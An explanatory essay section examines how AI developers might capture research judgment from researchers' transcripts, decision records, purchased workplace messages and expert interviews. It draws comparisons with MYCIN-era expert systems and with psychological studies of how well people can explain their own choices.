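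Yet these transcripts may be getting less informative. Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year. A correction shows where the researcher's judgment differed from the model's, so the average session now contains fewer of the moments a model could learn most from.

Mint reports that some executives urge staff to post in channels open to the whole company, so that AI agents have the latest information. At Zapier, an office automation software company, the chief executive recently sent 79% of his messages to such channels and the marketing chief sent 98%. An executive at Salesforce, which owns Slack, says the practice seems more common at AI laboratories and young companies. Mathijs De Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley, warns that people brainstorm more freely in private. A researcher who doubts a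 colleague's result may say so in a private message and keep quiet in a company-wide channel, so the policy could make the record larger but less frank.

### Anthropic's test on its researchers' detours

Anthropic has used its transcripts to test whether models can make research decisions. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, on open-ended problems. For example, a researcher might be looking for the cause of repeated crashes during training, or trying to explain a model's low test score. The test had three steps:

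1. Find a moment when the researcher took a detour, pursuing a direction that sent the session off course before it got back on track.
2. Show a model only the work up to that moment and ask what it would do next.
3. Have a separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judge whether the model or the researcher had the better next step.

Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. The sample is small enough that either figure could be off by about eight points by chance.

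Anthropic selected these cases because the researchers had chosen badly. As a check on the judge, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose researchers take a detour at one decision in ten. A model that won 64% of those comparisons and 20% of the rest would win 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24% overall. Anthropic doesn't say how common detours are, and a model that fails to beat a strong move may have suggested something nearly as good. Anthropic uses the researcher's choice as a yardstick for comparing models over time, and says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison between people and models. The selection matters less when comparing models, because every model was tested on the same moments.

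The 20% figure is good evidence that the judge didn't simply favor whatever a Claude model had written, though a milder bias could still have raised all the scores. A bigger problem is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge had evidence that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but it could only predict where the model's step would have led. It also had information about what eventually worked, so it could score a lucky guess as highly as a well-reasoned one.

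Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, lists the choice of moments, the narrow task and the Claude judge as caveats, but still thinks the result matters because research is mostly a long chain of next-step decisions. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* is more sceptical, pointing out that people invented several recent advances built around language models, such as letting a model look up documents or reason before it answers. A model could be very good at choosing the next step in a debugging session and never have an idea like that. Finding the cause of a crash also depends partly on implementation know-how, and someone had chosen the problem before each session began. Anthropic still lists choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends as human strengths.

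Anthropic used these logs for testing and doesn't say in its essay whether it has trained a model on them. A developer could, for example, train a model to predict the researcher's next step, but the model would learn the detours along with the good decisions. Rewarding the model when the judge prefers its suggestion would avoid that problem, but the model would then learn to match the preferences of a judge that has no results from trying those suggestions.

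### Five experiments considered, one run

The judge had to guess at outcomes because of selective labels, meaning that results exist only for the options someone chose. Suppose a laboratory considers five experiments each month and runs one. After a year, its records contain 60 ideas and 12 outcomes. A model can learn from these records which ideas the laboratory prefers, but not whether any of the 48 untested ideas would have worked better. Air Street Press gives the example of a laboratory that never uses a certain kind of electron microscopy because it doesn't own the microscope. A model trained on the laboratory's decisions would learn that this method is rarely the right choice.

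Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in a 2017 paper on bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have returned for trial. The researchers used the fact that some judges release more people than others. Laboratories also differ, and one may run an experiment that another rejected, but nobody can compare the results unless the laboratories share their records.

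If a laboratory's own choices vary, a standard formula can estimate how well a different way of choosing would have done. It is called the inverse-propensity estimate, and it gives an outcome more weight when the laboratory was unlikely to make that choice:

*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ × π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / *p*(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of logged decisions. For decision *i*, *x*ᵢ is the situation, *a*ᵢ is the option the laboratory chose, and *r*ᵢ is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The probability of choosing that option in that situation is *p* for the laboratory and π for the new policy.

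Suppose a laboratory has logged 20 decisions about whether to run a full experiment immediately or try a small pilot first, and wants to know how well it would have done by always running the full experiment.

| | Decisions | Chance of choosing the full experiment | Full experiments run | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 6 |
| New method | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |

Six of the ten full experiments succeeded, but this 60% rate gives too much weight to familiar methods, which were used in eight of the ten experiments and make up only half of the decisions. The formula corrects for this by counting each success with a familiar method as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and each success with a new method as 1 / 0.2 = 5. All six successes used familiar methods, so the policy's estimated success rate is (6 × 1.25 + 0 × 5) / 20 = 37.5%. If one of the two experiments with new methods had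 also succeeded, the estimate would have been (7.5 + 5) / 20 = 62.5%. A single result can change the estimate by 25 percentage points because the laboratory so rarely ran full experiments with new methods.

The formula fails completely for options that nobody tried. The filtering team rejected filtering by website without a single run, so no logged decisions match a policy of always filtering by website. Every term in the sum is therefore zero, and so is the estimate, however well the policy would have worked. Giving the missing outcomes more weight can't help, because their weight would be 1 / 0, which is undefined.

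Even for options that a laboratory did try, the formula requires the probability of each choice. A website that shows adverts at random can record these probabilities exactly, but researchers don't choose experiments at random. Someone would have to estimate the probabilities from the log, and the estimate will be wrong if the choice depended on something the log leaves out, such as a colleague's warning over lunch. Long projects are harder still, because if a team makes a dozen decisions, each between two equally likely options, on average only one project in 2¹² = 4,096 will match any particular sequence of choices.

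The obvious remedy is to try some of the rejected options. Air Street Press suggests that laboratories sometimes run their second choice, and that funders set aside a small part of a grant for this if the laboratory deposits both the decision record and the outcome. A laboratory that ran its second choice 10% of the time would learn about second choices but not about the other three ideas on each list. Choosing at random from every feasible experiment, as Jia and colleagues recommended for chemistry, would cover all five but test more poor ideas. A single laboratory would also learn very slowly, because at one experiment a month it would run its second choice only about once a year.

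### Writing down the decision before the outcome

Air Street Press proposes a decision record with six parts. The filtering team could have written this one in the third week, after its surprising gain on the reading test:

- The evidence available at the time: a gain of four points on one test, and none on the others.
- The candidates considered, including any that someone dismissed in a sentence: repeat the run with new starting weights, check for leaked test questions, or train a larger model.
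- The expected result of each candidate, with the team's confidence and the cost: for the repeat runs, a 60% chance that the gain survives, for one night of machine time.
- The choice and the reason: repeat the run first, because the machines are free tonight.
- What happened next: the gain survived.
- How the evidence changed the team's view: luck now seems unlikely, but leaked questions would produce the same pattern.

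The team must date the first four parts before it sees the outcome. If its members disagree, the record should keep each person's view, because an agreed summary would leave out the same information that papers do. Registered reports also fix a plan in advance, but they don't show the rejected alternatives or how the plan changed.

The essay says such records should emerge from the work itself, since scientists who reconstruct their reasoning later will tidy it up. That is hard to combine with the third part, because an agent could draft the evidence and the outcome from logs but can't recover a level of confidence that nobody expressed. Someone has to stop and think about it, and people who know that others will score the record may write with the scorers in mind. The essay suggests ten minutes of honest reflection for each decision, which would be two hours over three months for the filtering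 team's dozen decisions.

Air Street Press proposes a test of whether these records teach taste. One model would be given papers alone and another papers plus decision histories, and both would rank the next experiments on unfamiliar projects. Experts would rank the same options before anyone knew the outcomes. The models would be scored on how much information their choices gained for the money and time spent, how accurate their stated confidence was, and how quickly they gave up on weak ideas. Histories that helped only in the laboratory that produced them would be useful organisational memory, but if they helped elsewhere, they would contain judgment that transfers.

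This is a good test, but it would also have the selective labels problem unless someone ran the rejected options. With five candidates for each of 100 decisions, that would take 500 experiments instead of 100. Training a third model on histories in shuffled order, as Gong, Gu and colleagues did with code histories, would also help check that the sequence of decisions matters and not just the extra text. Their result and Ji and Ding's are encouraging, but neither study checked choices on unfamiliar projects against real outcomes, and no one has yet run the proposed test.

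### Tools that keep a research group's knowledge

Some academic groups have begun to collect such records for their own use. An Air Street Press essay describes a genome editing group at Cambridge, led by Alasdair Russell, that logs its spoken and written exchanges. The group turns ideas into points on a growing graph. A point branches when a meeting produces two plausible experiments, and it goes dark when people quietly stop pursuing the idea. One agent scores the ideas for novelty, and another tries to learn how the scientists think. The essay gives no results from either agent.

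*AquiLLM* (Stark, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that an astrophysics group at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses to search its documents with a language model. The group can attach written instructions, such as plotting standards or a data-processing checklist, to a collection of documents. The system adds these instructions automatically when someone starts a conversation about that collection. In an earlier evaluation, five astronomers from one group rated 141 answers based on 31 astronomy documents. The system did best on factual retrieval and scientific interpretation, and worst when comparing several sources.

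That evaluation covered formal documents. Stark and colleagues say they have not yet tested the system on meeting minutes, Slack messages or code comments, where we would expect to find most of a group's informal habits. The instructions they describe are also mainly implementation know-how, which can teach a new student how to process a spectrum but not how to judge whether it is worth taking.

### What is known about training on a company's own staff

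The best-documented attempt to collect training data from a technology company's own staff was Meta's Model Capability Initiative, announced in April 2026. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* reports that the program recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on computers in the United States. Its stated purpose was to improve skills far more basic than research judgment. According to Mathur's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta said in an internal announcement that models were good at research and coding but still had trouble with things like dropdown menus.

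The programme could have captured much more than that. In *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history*, Jacobs cites internal documents, seen by Reuters, showing that the programme covered more than 200 apps and websites and included the contents of emails and messages. One employee argued that the data could teach a model which document to paste something into and what to do next, which would be closer to judgment. Meta called the staff's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not address the technical details.

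More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, partly because it might capture passwords and immigration documents. On 22 June, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta had then paused the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. It's unclear what Meta had done with the data by then. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, a manager said in July that the company had not used the data to train its latest models, but technology chief Andrew Bosworth said the data had been more useful than expected.

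We know even less about training on researchers' decisions. A laboratory that does this has little reason to announce it, and "internal data" in a public statement about what a model learned from could mean anything from bug reports to design documents. We also don't know how much of their chat and transcripts laboratories keep, or for how long.

Other companies plan to generate new records instead of mining old ones. Former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers founded Periodic Labs, which announced $300 million in funding in 2025 to build automated laboratories for the physical sciences. The company argues that these laboratories will produce negative results, which scientists seldom publish. An automated laboratory could also record every option its software considered and the probability of each choice, and it could pick some experiments at random. The inverse-propensity formula would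 then work much better than it does on a human team's log. But the records would cover only the materials and goals that people had chosen for the laboratory, and no one has yet shown that a model trained on them would make better choices in another field.

### Buying other companies' messages

AI developers can also buy records of how people work. Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* describes SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups shut down and licenses their emails, documents, code and Slack messages to developers. It arranged nearly 100 such deals in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each. Developers use the data to build simulated workplaces where agents can practise tasks.

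A much larger sale followed the collapse of Spirit Airlines in May 2026. Google offered $10 million, less than two cents a message, for data including about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. ConsumerAffairs' *Why is Google buying defunct Spirit Airlines’ internal data?* reports that Google outbid Mercor, an AI data company that had offered $7.5 million. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a judge approved the sale in November. The flight attendants' union had dropped its objection after Google agreed to exclude medical, disciplinary and some other records, and to have an independent assessor review the removal of identifying details.

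These records are a poor source of research taste. An airline's messages contain many decisions about schedules and staff, but few about which experiment to run. The records of a failed software or biotechnology start-up are more relevant, and the outcome is known. But the company may have failed because of a bad idea, a bad market or a lost investor, so a model can't infer from the failure which technical decisions were wrong.

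Removing names protects people but may also remove useful information. In a research group's chat, a doubt deserves more weight when it comes from someone who is usually right. A seller could replace each name with a consistent code, which would preserve each person's track record but make people easier to identify. ConsumerAffairs notes that context alone can sometimes identify a person in a large collection of connected messages. Identifying someone would be easier still in the filtering team's chat, because the team has only four members.

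### Secrecy and the advantage over outsiders

A large laboratory could collect far more decisions than outsiders can. If it recorded one decision from each of 500 researchers every working day, it would have 115,000 after a year of 230 working days, almost nine times as many as Gong, Gu and colleagues extracted from public code. A university group could use public training logs, but these cover few projects. AI companies may also learn from outside users of their agents. In 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to allow training on chats and coding sessions unless the user opts out, though the change didn't apply to business accounts.

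Training on secret records is also risky for the laboratory, because a customer might get the model to reveal an unpublished method it had learned from the company's chat. A search tool can check whether each user has permission to see a document, but nobody can apply such a check reliably once training has mixed thousands of documents into a model's weights. The laboratory could avoid the problem by keeping the model for its own staff. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed already expected companies to do this with their most capable research systems, for other reasons.

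The advantage would be greatest for frequent decisions with quick results, such as which run to try next. If the same 500 researchers each chose two projects a year, the laboratory would record only 1,000 project choices, many influenced by the same managers and business plan. It might wait years to learn which were good, and it would have no outcomes for the projects it turned down unless a rival pursued them and published the results.

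## Asking experts to write down their judgment

A developer who wants to know how good researchers make choices could ask them. AI researchers tried this in many subjects in the 1970s and 1980s by building expert systems, programs that applied rules obtained largely by interviewing specialists. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team began in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. MYCIN, developed in the 1970s, identified the bacteria likely to be causing a serious infection and recommended antibiotics.

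The work created a new job, the knowledge engineer. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described this person as someone who applies AI research methods to problems that require an expert's knowledge. In practice, knowledge engineers spent much of their time questioning specialists and turning the answers into code.

### How a rule got into MYCIN

*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, shows someone entering a rule in 1974. The user typed the conditions and the conclusion in simplified English. The program asked how certain the conclusion was on a scale of 1 to 10, and the user typed 9. It then printed its own version for approval, which amounted to this:

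- If the sample came from the patient's blood,
- and the organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold a certain purple stain),
- and it is shaped like a rod,
- and it grows without oxygen,
- and it probably entered the body through the gut,
- then there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is a bacteroides.

Typing in a rule was quick, but correcting it could take many rounds:

1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
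2. The engineer changes them.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to check that the advice is still consistent.
4. If there is a problem, the engineer discusses it with the expert and they go back to step 1.
5. The expert tries the new version on new cases until a problem appears.
6. If many cases go by without a problem, they stop. Otherwise they go back to step 1.

Some faults came from the way the rules combined, so an expert could not have found them by checking each rule separately. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *x* and *y*, MYCIN gave it a certainty of *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so 0.4 and 0.5 made 0.7. It added up the evidence against a conclusion in the same way, then subtracted. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, describes how eight or nine supporting rules could reach a combined certainty of 0.999, which one opposing rule of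 0.8 would reduce to 0.199. MYCIN ignored certainties of 0.2 or less, so one rule could cancel all the others. The developers fixed this by dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives 0.199 / 0.2 = 0.995.

The experts' numbers also combined how likely a conclusion was with how much it mattered. One rule made MYCIN consider *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns. Other bacteria can infect burns too, but the experts gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so missing it is dangerous. A researcher who rates a project 8 out of 10 may similarly mean that it will probably work, or that it would matter a great deal if it did. Asking for two numbers would separate these judgments, but *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's final chapter, says this required more precision than the experts were willing or able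 to supply.

MYCIN still gave good advice. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists judge treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who or what had recommended them. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, while the rates for five Stanford faculty members ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. So for a narrow medical problem, experts had put enough of their judgment into words for a program to match them.

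### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum used the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the slow transfer of knowledge from people to programs. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and about 500 in its last version. Its builders admitted they had underestimated the intellectual effort involved. They had expected experts to write each rule without looking at the others, but some couldn't decide how strong a piece of evidence was until they had compared the rule with similar ones.

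Rules also had exceptions. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck described experts who agree to a rule and then remember cases where it fails, until their knowledge is in danger of becoming "ten thousand special cases". MYCIN's builders counted how often each rule applied and found some that never did. Some of these contained mistakes, while others covered very unusual patients. The builders kept the rules for unusual patients, because much of an expert's skill lies in handling rare cases, but they couldn't identify those rules from the counts alone.

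A correct rule can also omit the reason for it. William Clancey argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN's rules rested on deeper knowledge that nobody had made explicit. His best-known example is the rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule didn't mention this. A doctor who knows the reason may break the rule to save a child's life, while a program that has only the rule can't tell when breaking it would be worthwhile. Research advice such as "Repeat a surprising result before building on it" has the same limitation. It is usually right, but someone who doesn't know that its purpose is to rule out luck will waste a night repeating a forty-point gain that is too large to be luck.

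The rules also needed upkeep. XCON, an expert system that the computer maker Digital Equipment used to check customers' orders, had about 6,200 rules by 1987, and its maintainers expected to change about half of them every year as the products changed. MYCIN's builders had no tools for reaching agreement when experts used different concepts, so they put one person, whom they called a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

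They tried to let experts enter rules without a knowledge engineer, mostly without success. They observed that experts in more complex subjects seemed to have less time to spare. They also considered a program that would take rules from journal articles, but a person would first have to rewrite the articles in simpler language, which looked like as much work as writing the rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems* (1986) contrasted the public's unrealistic expectations with case studies of real projects, and offered guidelines for choosing problems that suited the method.

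### Whether experts follow rules at all

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, thought that better interviews would not solve the problem. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that experts, unlike beginners, don't follow rules. An expert sees that a situation resembles earlier ones and knows what to do. When an interviewer insists on a rule, the expert recalls the ones she learned as a beginner, so a program built from her answers will be competent at best.

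Hubert Dreyfus told a story about Air Force instructors who taught student pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order. The instructors believed they used this order themselves. Psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes in a simulator and found that they weren't following it, or any other rule the psychologists could identify.

This is a good reason to distrust a rule that an expert merely recites. But MYCIN's results suggest that a program can reach the right answer using rules its experts don't follow. MYCIN also chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms. Nobody can write out such a list for someone deciding what to study next, so the Dreyfus brothers' argument is stronger for research taste than for choosing an antibiotic.

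The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who began observing expert-system laboratories in 1986, thought the engineers' assumptions were part of the problem. They spoke of extracting knowledge, as if it were a substance inside the expert's head. They usually interviewed a single expert and seldom watched anyone at work, so they missed what the expert did but didn't think to mention, and what the expert got from colleagues. If Forsythe was right, some of the difficulty came from a poor method and would have eased if the engineers had spent more time in hospital wards.

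Forsythe also asked the AI researchers about their own work. They tended to describe solving problems and writing programs, and to leave out the meetings, messages and administration that she saw took up much of their day. Researchers who describe how they choose projects may similarly leave out the conversations that led to the choice.

### What people can report about their choices

Psychologists have tested whether people know why they make the choices they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. Of these shoppers, 40% preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the knit or how sheer the stockings were. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

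Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choice, so they offer a plausible theory instead. In several of their studies, outsiders who only read a description of the situation gave the same explanations as the people who had taken part. An explanation like that can't teach a model much, because the model could have produced it without the expert. But their task of choosing between identical stockings is unusual, because none of the reasons people would normally give can be right. A scientist choosing between three real projects has good reasons available, and she may have used some of them.

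Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on when and how the researcher asks for it. People can usually say what they are thinking while they think it, because they only have to voice what already has their attention. Explaining their thinking requires additional thoughts, which can change how they do the task. If they explain it much later, they may have forgotten what they thought and will fill the gaps with theory. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies and found that thinking aloud slowed people down but didn't noticeably affect how well they did. People who had to explain their thinking did better than people who worked silently.

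Explaining a judgment can also make it worse. In 1991, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who weren't asked for reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with a ranking by trained tasters. For students who analysed their reasons before rating the jams, the average correlation was 0.11.

The member of the filtering team who distrusts the four-point gain might be asked for her reasons at three points. If she talks while she looks at the results, she may say "only the reading test moved, that's odd, where did those questions come from?" If she has to justify her decision an hour later, she may write that good practice requires a check for leaked questions. After the paper comes out, she may remember having suspected a leak from the start. The first report is untidy, but it includes the cue that made her suspicious, while the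 other two are closer to what a textbook contains.

Even thinking aloud misses some of an expert's judgment because, as Ericsson and Simon accepted, practised people recognise things without any intermediate thoughts to report. When the team's most experienced member saw that an error curve was too smooth, all she could have said was "that looks wrong". A recording would still preserve her verdict and when she reached it, and a developer could pair these with the curve. Similarly, MYCIN's builders found that experts criticised rules more easily when they saw what the rules did in a particular case than when they considered them in the abstract.

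### What AI companies pay experts for

AI companies now buy expert knowledge on a scale that knowledge engineers never approached. The data company Mercor said in October 2025 that it paid more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million would buy about 17,600 hours of work. The same month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write tasks and build financial models.

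The experts write worked solutions or step-by-step reasoning traces, correct a model's attempts, and write grading rubrics, which list what a good answer should or shouldn't contain. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical advice, OpenAI had 262 doctors write 48,562 rubric criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets.

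A rubric is quite like MYCIN's rules and can go wrong in the same ways. Suppose a rubric for research plans gives five points for repeating a surprising result with new starting weights. A plan without the repeat would lose those points even if the result was far too large to be luck. The doctors avoided much of this problem by writing criteria for particular conversations, which didn't have to hold in general. But this approach requires someone to write thousands of criteria.

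Companies also ask people for work they did in other jobs. In January 2026, Wired reported on a project by OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training-data company. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026), which repeats Wired's account, contractors upload real work from past or current jobs so that OpenAI can test its systems on similar tasks. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that they also supply the original request, and describes the purpose as training as well as testing.

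Liberal.gr, a Greek news site citing Wired, reports that OpenAI wanted the actual file, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or code repository, not a summary. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing". Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that any laboratory doing this was taking a great risk because it relies on the contractors to decide what is confidential.

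A request and a finished file show what someone asked for and what an expert considered good enough. Like a published paper, they leave out the drafts the expert abandoned and why. A reasoning trace can have the same gap, because a contractor who already knows the answer will often write down only the steps that lead to it, as Medawar accused scientists of doing in their papers.

The main obstacle to collecting something better is probably getting researchers to record real decisions as they make them, as decision records are meant to do, and then finding out how the decisions turned out. Money is a smaller obstacle. At $85 an hour, ten minutes of an expert's time costs about $14, so 13,271 short notes on research decisions would cost about $188,000. That is one note for each decision in the set Gong, Gu and colleagues took from code histories. Leading researchers would charge more, but even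 ten times that sum is small for a large AI company.

### Whether reasons add anything to verdicts

If it is worth paying experts to write down their reasons, a model trained on their verdicts and reasons should make better choices than one trained on the verdicts alone. Nobody seems to have tested this for research judgment, though there is some indirect evidence from other fields.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to mark about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers trained one judge model on these marks and another only on whether the final answers were right. Each judge picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The judge trained on marked steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other. The two judges learned from different sets of solutions,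 so the comparison isn't exact, but marking the steps also gave better results in smaller experiments with matched data.

Those marks show where a solution goes wrong but don't explain why. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2022) tested written explanations more directly by adding them to the worked examples in a model's prompt. On 40 difficult language tasks, explanations improved the results of the largest model, but smaller models didn't benefit. Explanations that the researchers selected or edited to work well helped more than untested ones, which suggests that developers can't assume any explanation an expert writes will help.

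Both studies used questions with known answers. For research choices, the nearest result is still that small models predicted a journal's tier better after training on labels alone than after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. But the model wrote the reasoning in that study, so the result isn't evidence against using experts' reasons. A direct test would give one model each expert's verdict, a second the verdict and the reason, and a third the verdict with a reason taken from a different case. If the second model did no better than the third, any gain over the first would come from having extra text rather than from what the expert said.

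### Inferring the rules from what experts do

A developer can also infer an expert's rules from her decisions instead of interviewing her. DENDRAL's builders similarly wrote Meta-DENDRAL to derive rules from examples of mass spectra. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two approaches on soybean diseases. Rules that a program derived from 290 diagnosed plants identified the disease in 97.6% of new cases, while rules from interviews with a plant pathologist identified it in 71.8%.

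*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a language model. The data came from online mathematics lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each example included a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert would have given. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and summarised their thinking in three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

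Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to describe in steps how the experts think. They gave it 320 of these examples and had it write one version with three steps, like the interview framework, and another with no limit on the number of steps. It wrote a third version without seeing any examples. GPT-4o then used each version to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding.

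In a second experiment, people who had never tutored mathematics read one set of guidance, or none, and wrote replies themselves. The researchers kept 456 of the 500 people they recruited. The last column of the table shows how far these novices' scores for usefulness and caring fell below the experts'.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
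| Experts' own framework, from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no examples | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, from examples | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from examples, any number | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps did best in both experiments, with a statistically significant lead over the experts' framework each time. Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can say and that a model can recover some of that knowledge from their behaviour. The result held when another company's model did the scoring, and largely held when two Claude models did everything. But the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku did better with the experts' framework than with its own steps.

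The title overstates the result, however. GPT-4o's steps did about as well as the experts' framework even when the model had seen no examples, so the interviews produced nothing more helpful than the model's general knowledge. The framework is mainly a list of categories to choose from, such as "guess" or "careless" for the error and "provide a hint" for the strategy. The winning guidance was a set of instructions for tutors, starting with praise for the pupil's effort. Nobody asked the experts to write instructions for beginners, so some of the difference may come from the format.

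The gain was also mostly in tone. Novices who read the winning guidance wrote more caring replies than those who read the experts' framework, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of their replies began with phrases like "Good try". GPT-4o's overall scores did not differ significantly between the winning guidance and general teaching tips from two university websites, although its replies were less useful with the tips. Language models did all the scoring in the main experiments. Eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. No pupil saw any of the replies, so we don't know whether they would have helped anyone learn.

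This study's data may be its most useful part for research taste. Each example pairs a novice's response with an expert's response to the same situation, so a model can learn what the expert does differently. Someone could collect similar pairs by asking a first-year student and an experienced researcher what they would do next on the same project. Gong, Gu and colleagues had only one team's decisions when they used a model to distil advice from code histories. But comparing two research plans is harder than judging a reply to a wrong sum, which takes a tutor seconds. The judge would have to guess which plan was better or pay someone to carry out both.

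### What has changed since MYCIN

A modern model doesn't need a complete set of rules, which removes much of the old bottleneck. It can learn from unexplained examples, and it can treat an exception as another example. It can also read journal articles as written. If two experts disagree, a developer can train on both opinions without giving one expert the final say, although the model may then learn only that they disagree, not who is right.

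Models can also conduct the interviews. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that asks employees, one after another, what the columns of a data table mean. After each answer it updates its description of the table, criticises the result and decides whom to ask next. It recovered everything in 94.9% of 864 trials, sometimes without speaking to the one employee who had known it all at the start. The agent was good at finding out who knew what, which would help with relational tacit knowledge. But other language models played the employees, and each had its facts in writing from the start, so the trials couldn't show whether the agent can help a person say something she has never put into words.

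Experts who write rationales can still leave out the same things they left out of rules, and their scores still mix how likely a project is to work with how much it would matter. Testing a model's research judgment may also be harder than testing MYCIN was. MYCIN's builders could rerun a library of old cases overnight and ask an expert about any advice that had changed. For research judgment, developers have few old cases in which anyone knows how the rejected options would have turned out.

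A trained model's mistakes are also harder to correct in one respect. When MYCIN gave bad advice, its builders could trace the reasoning, find the rule responsible and change it. A model that has learned from thousands of examples that a line of research is a dead end may have no single rule to change when a new result reopens it. The developer would have to supply the new result whenever the question comes up, or collect new judgments and retrain the model.
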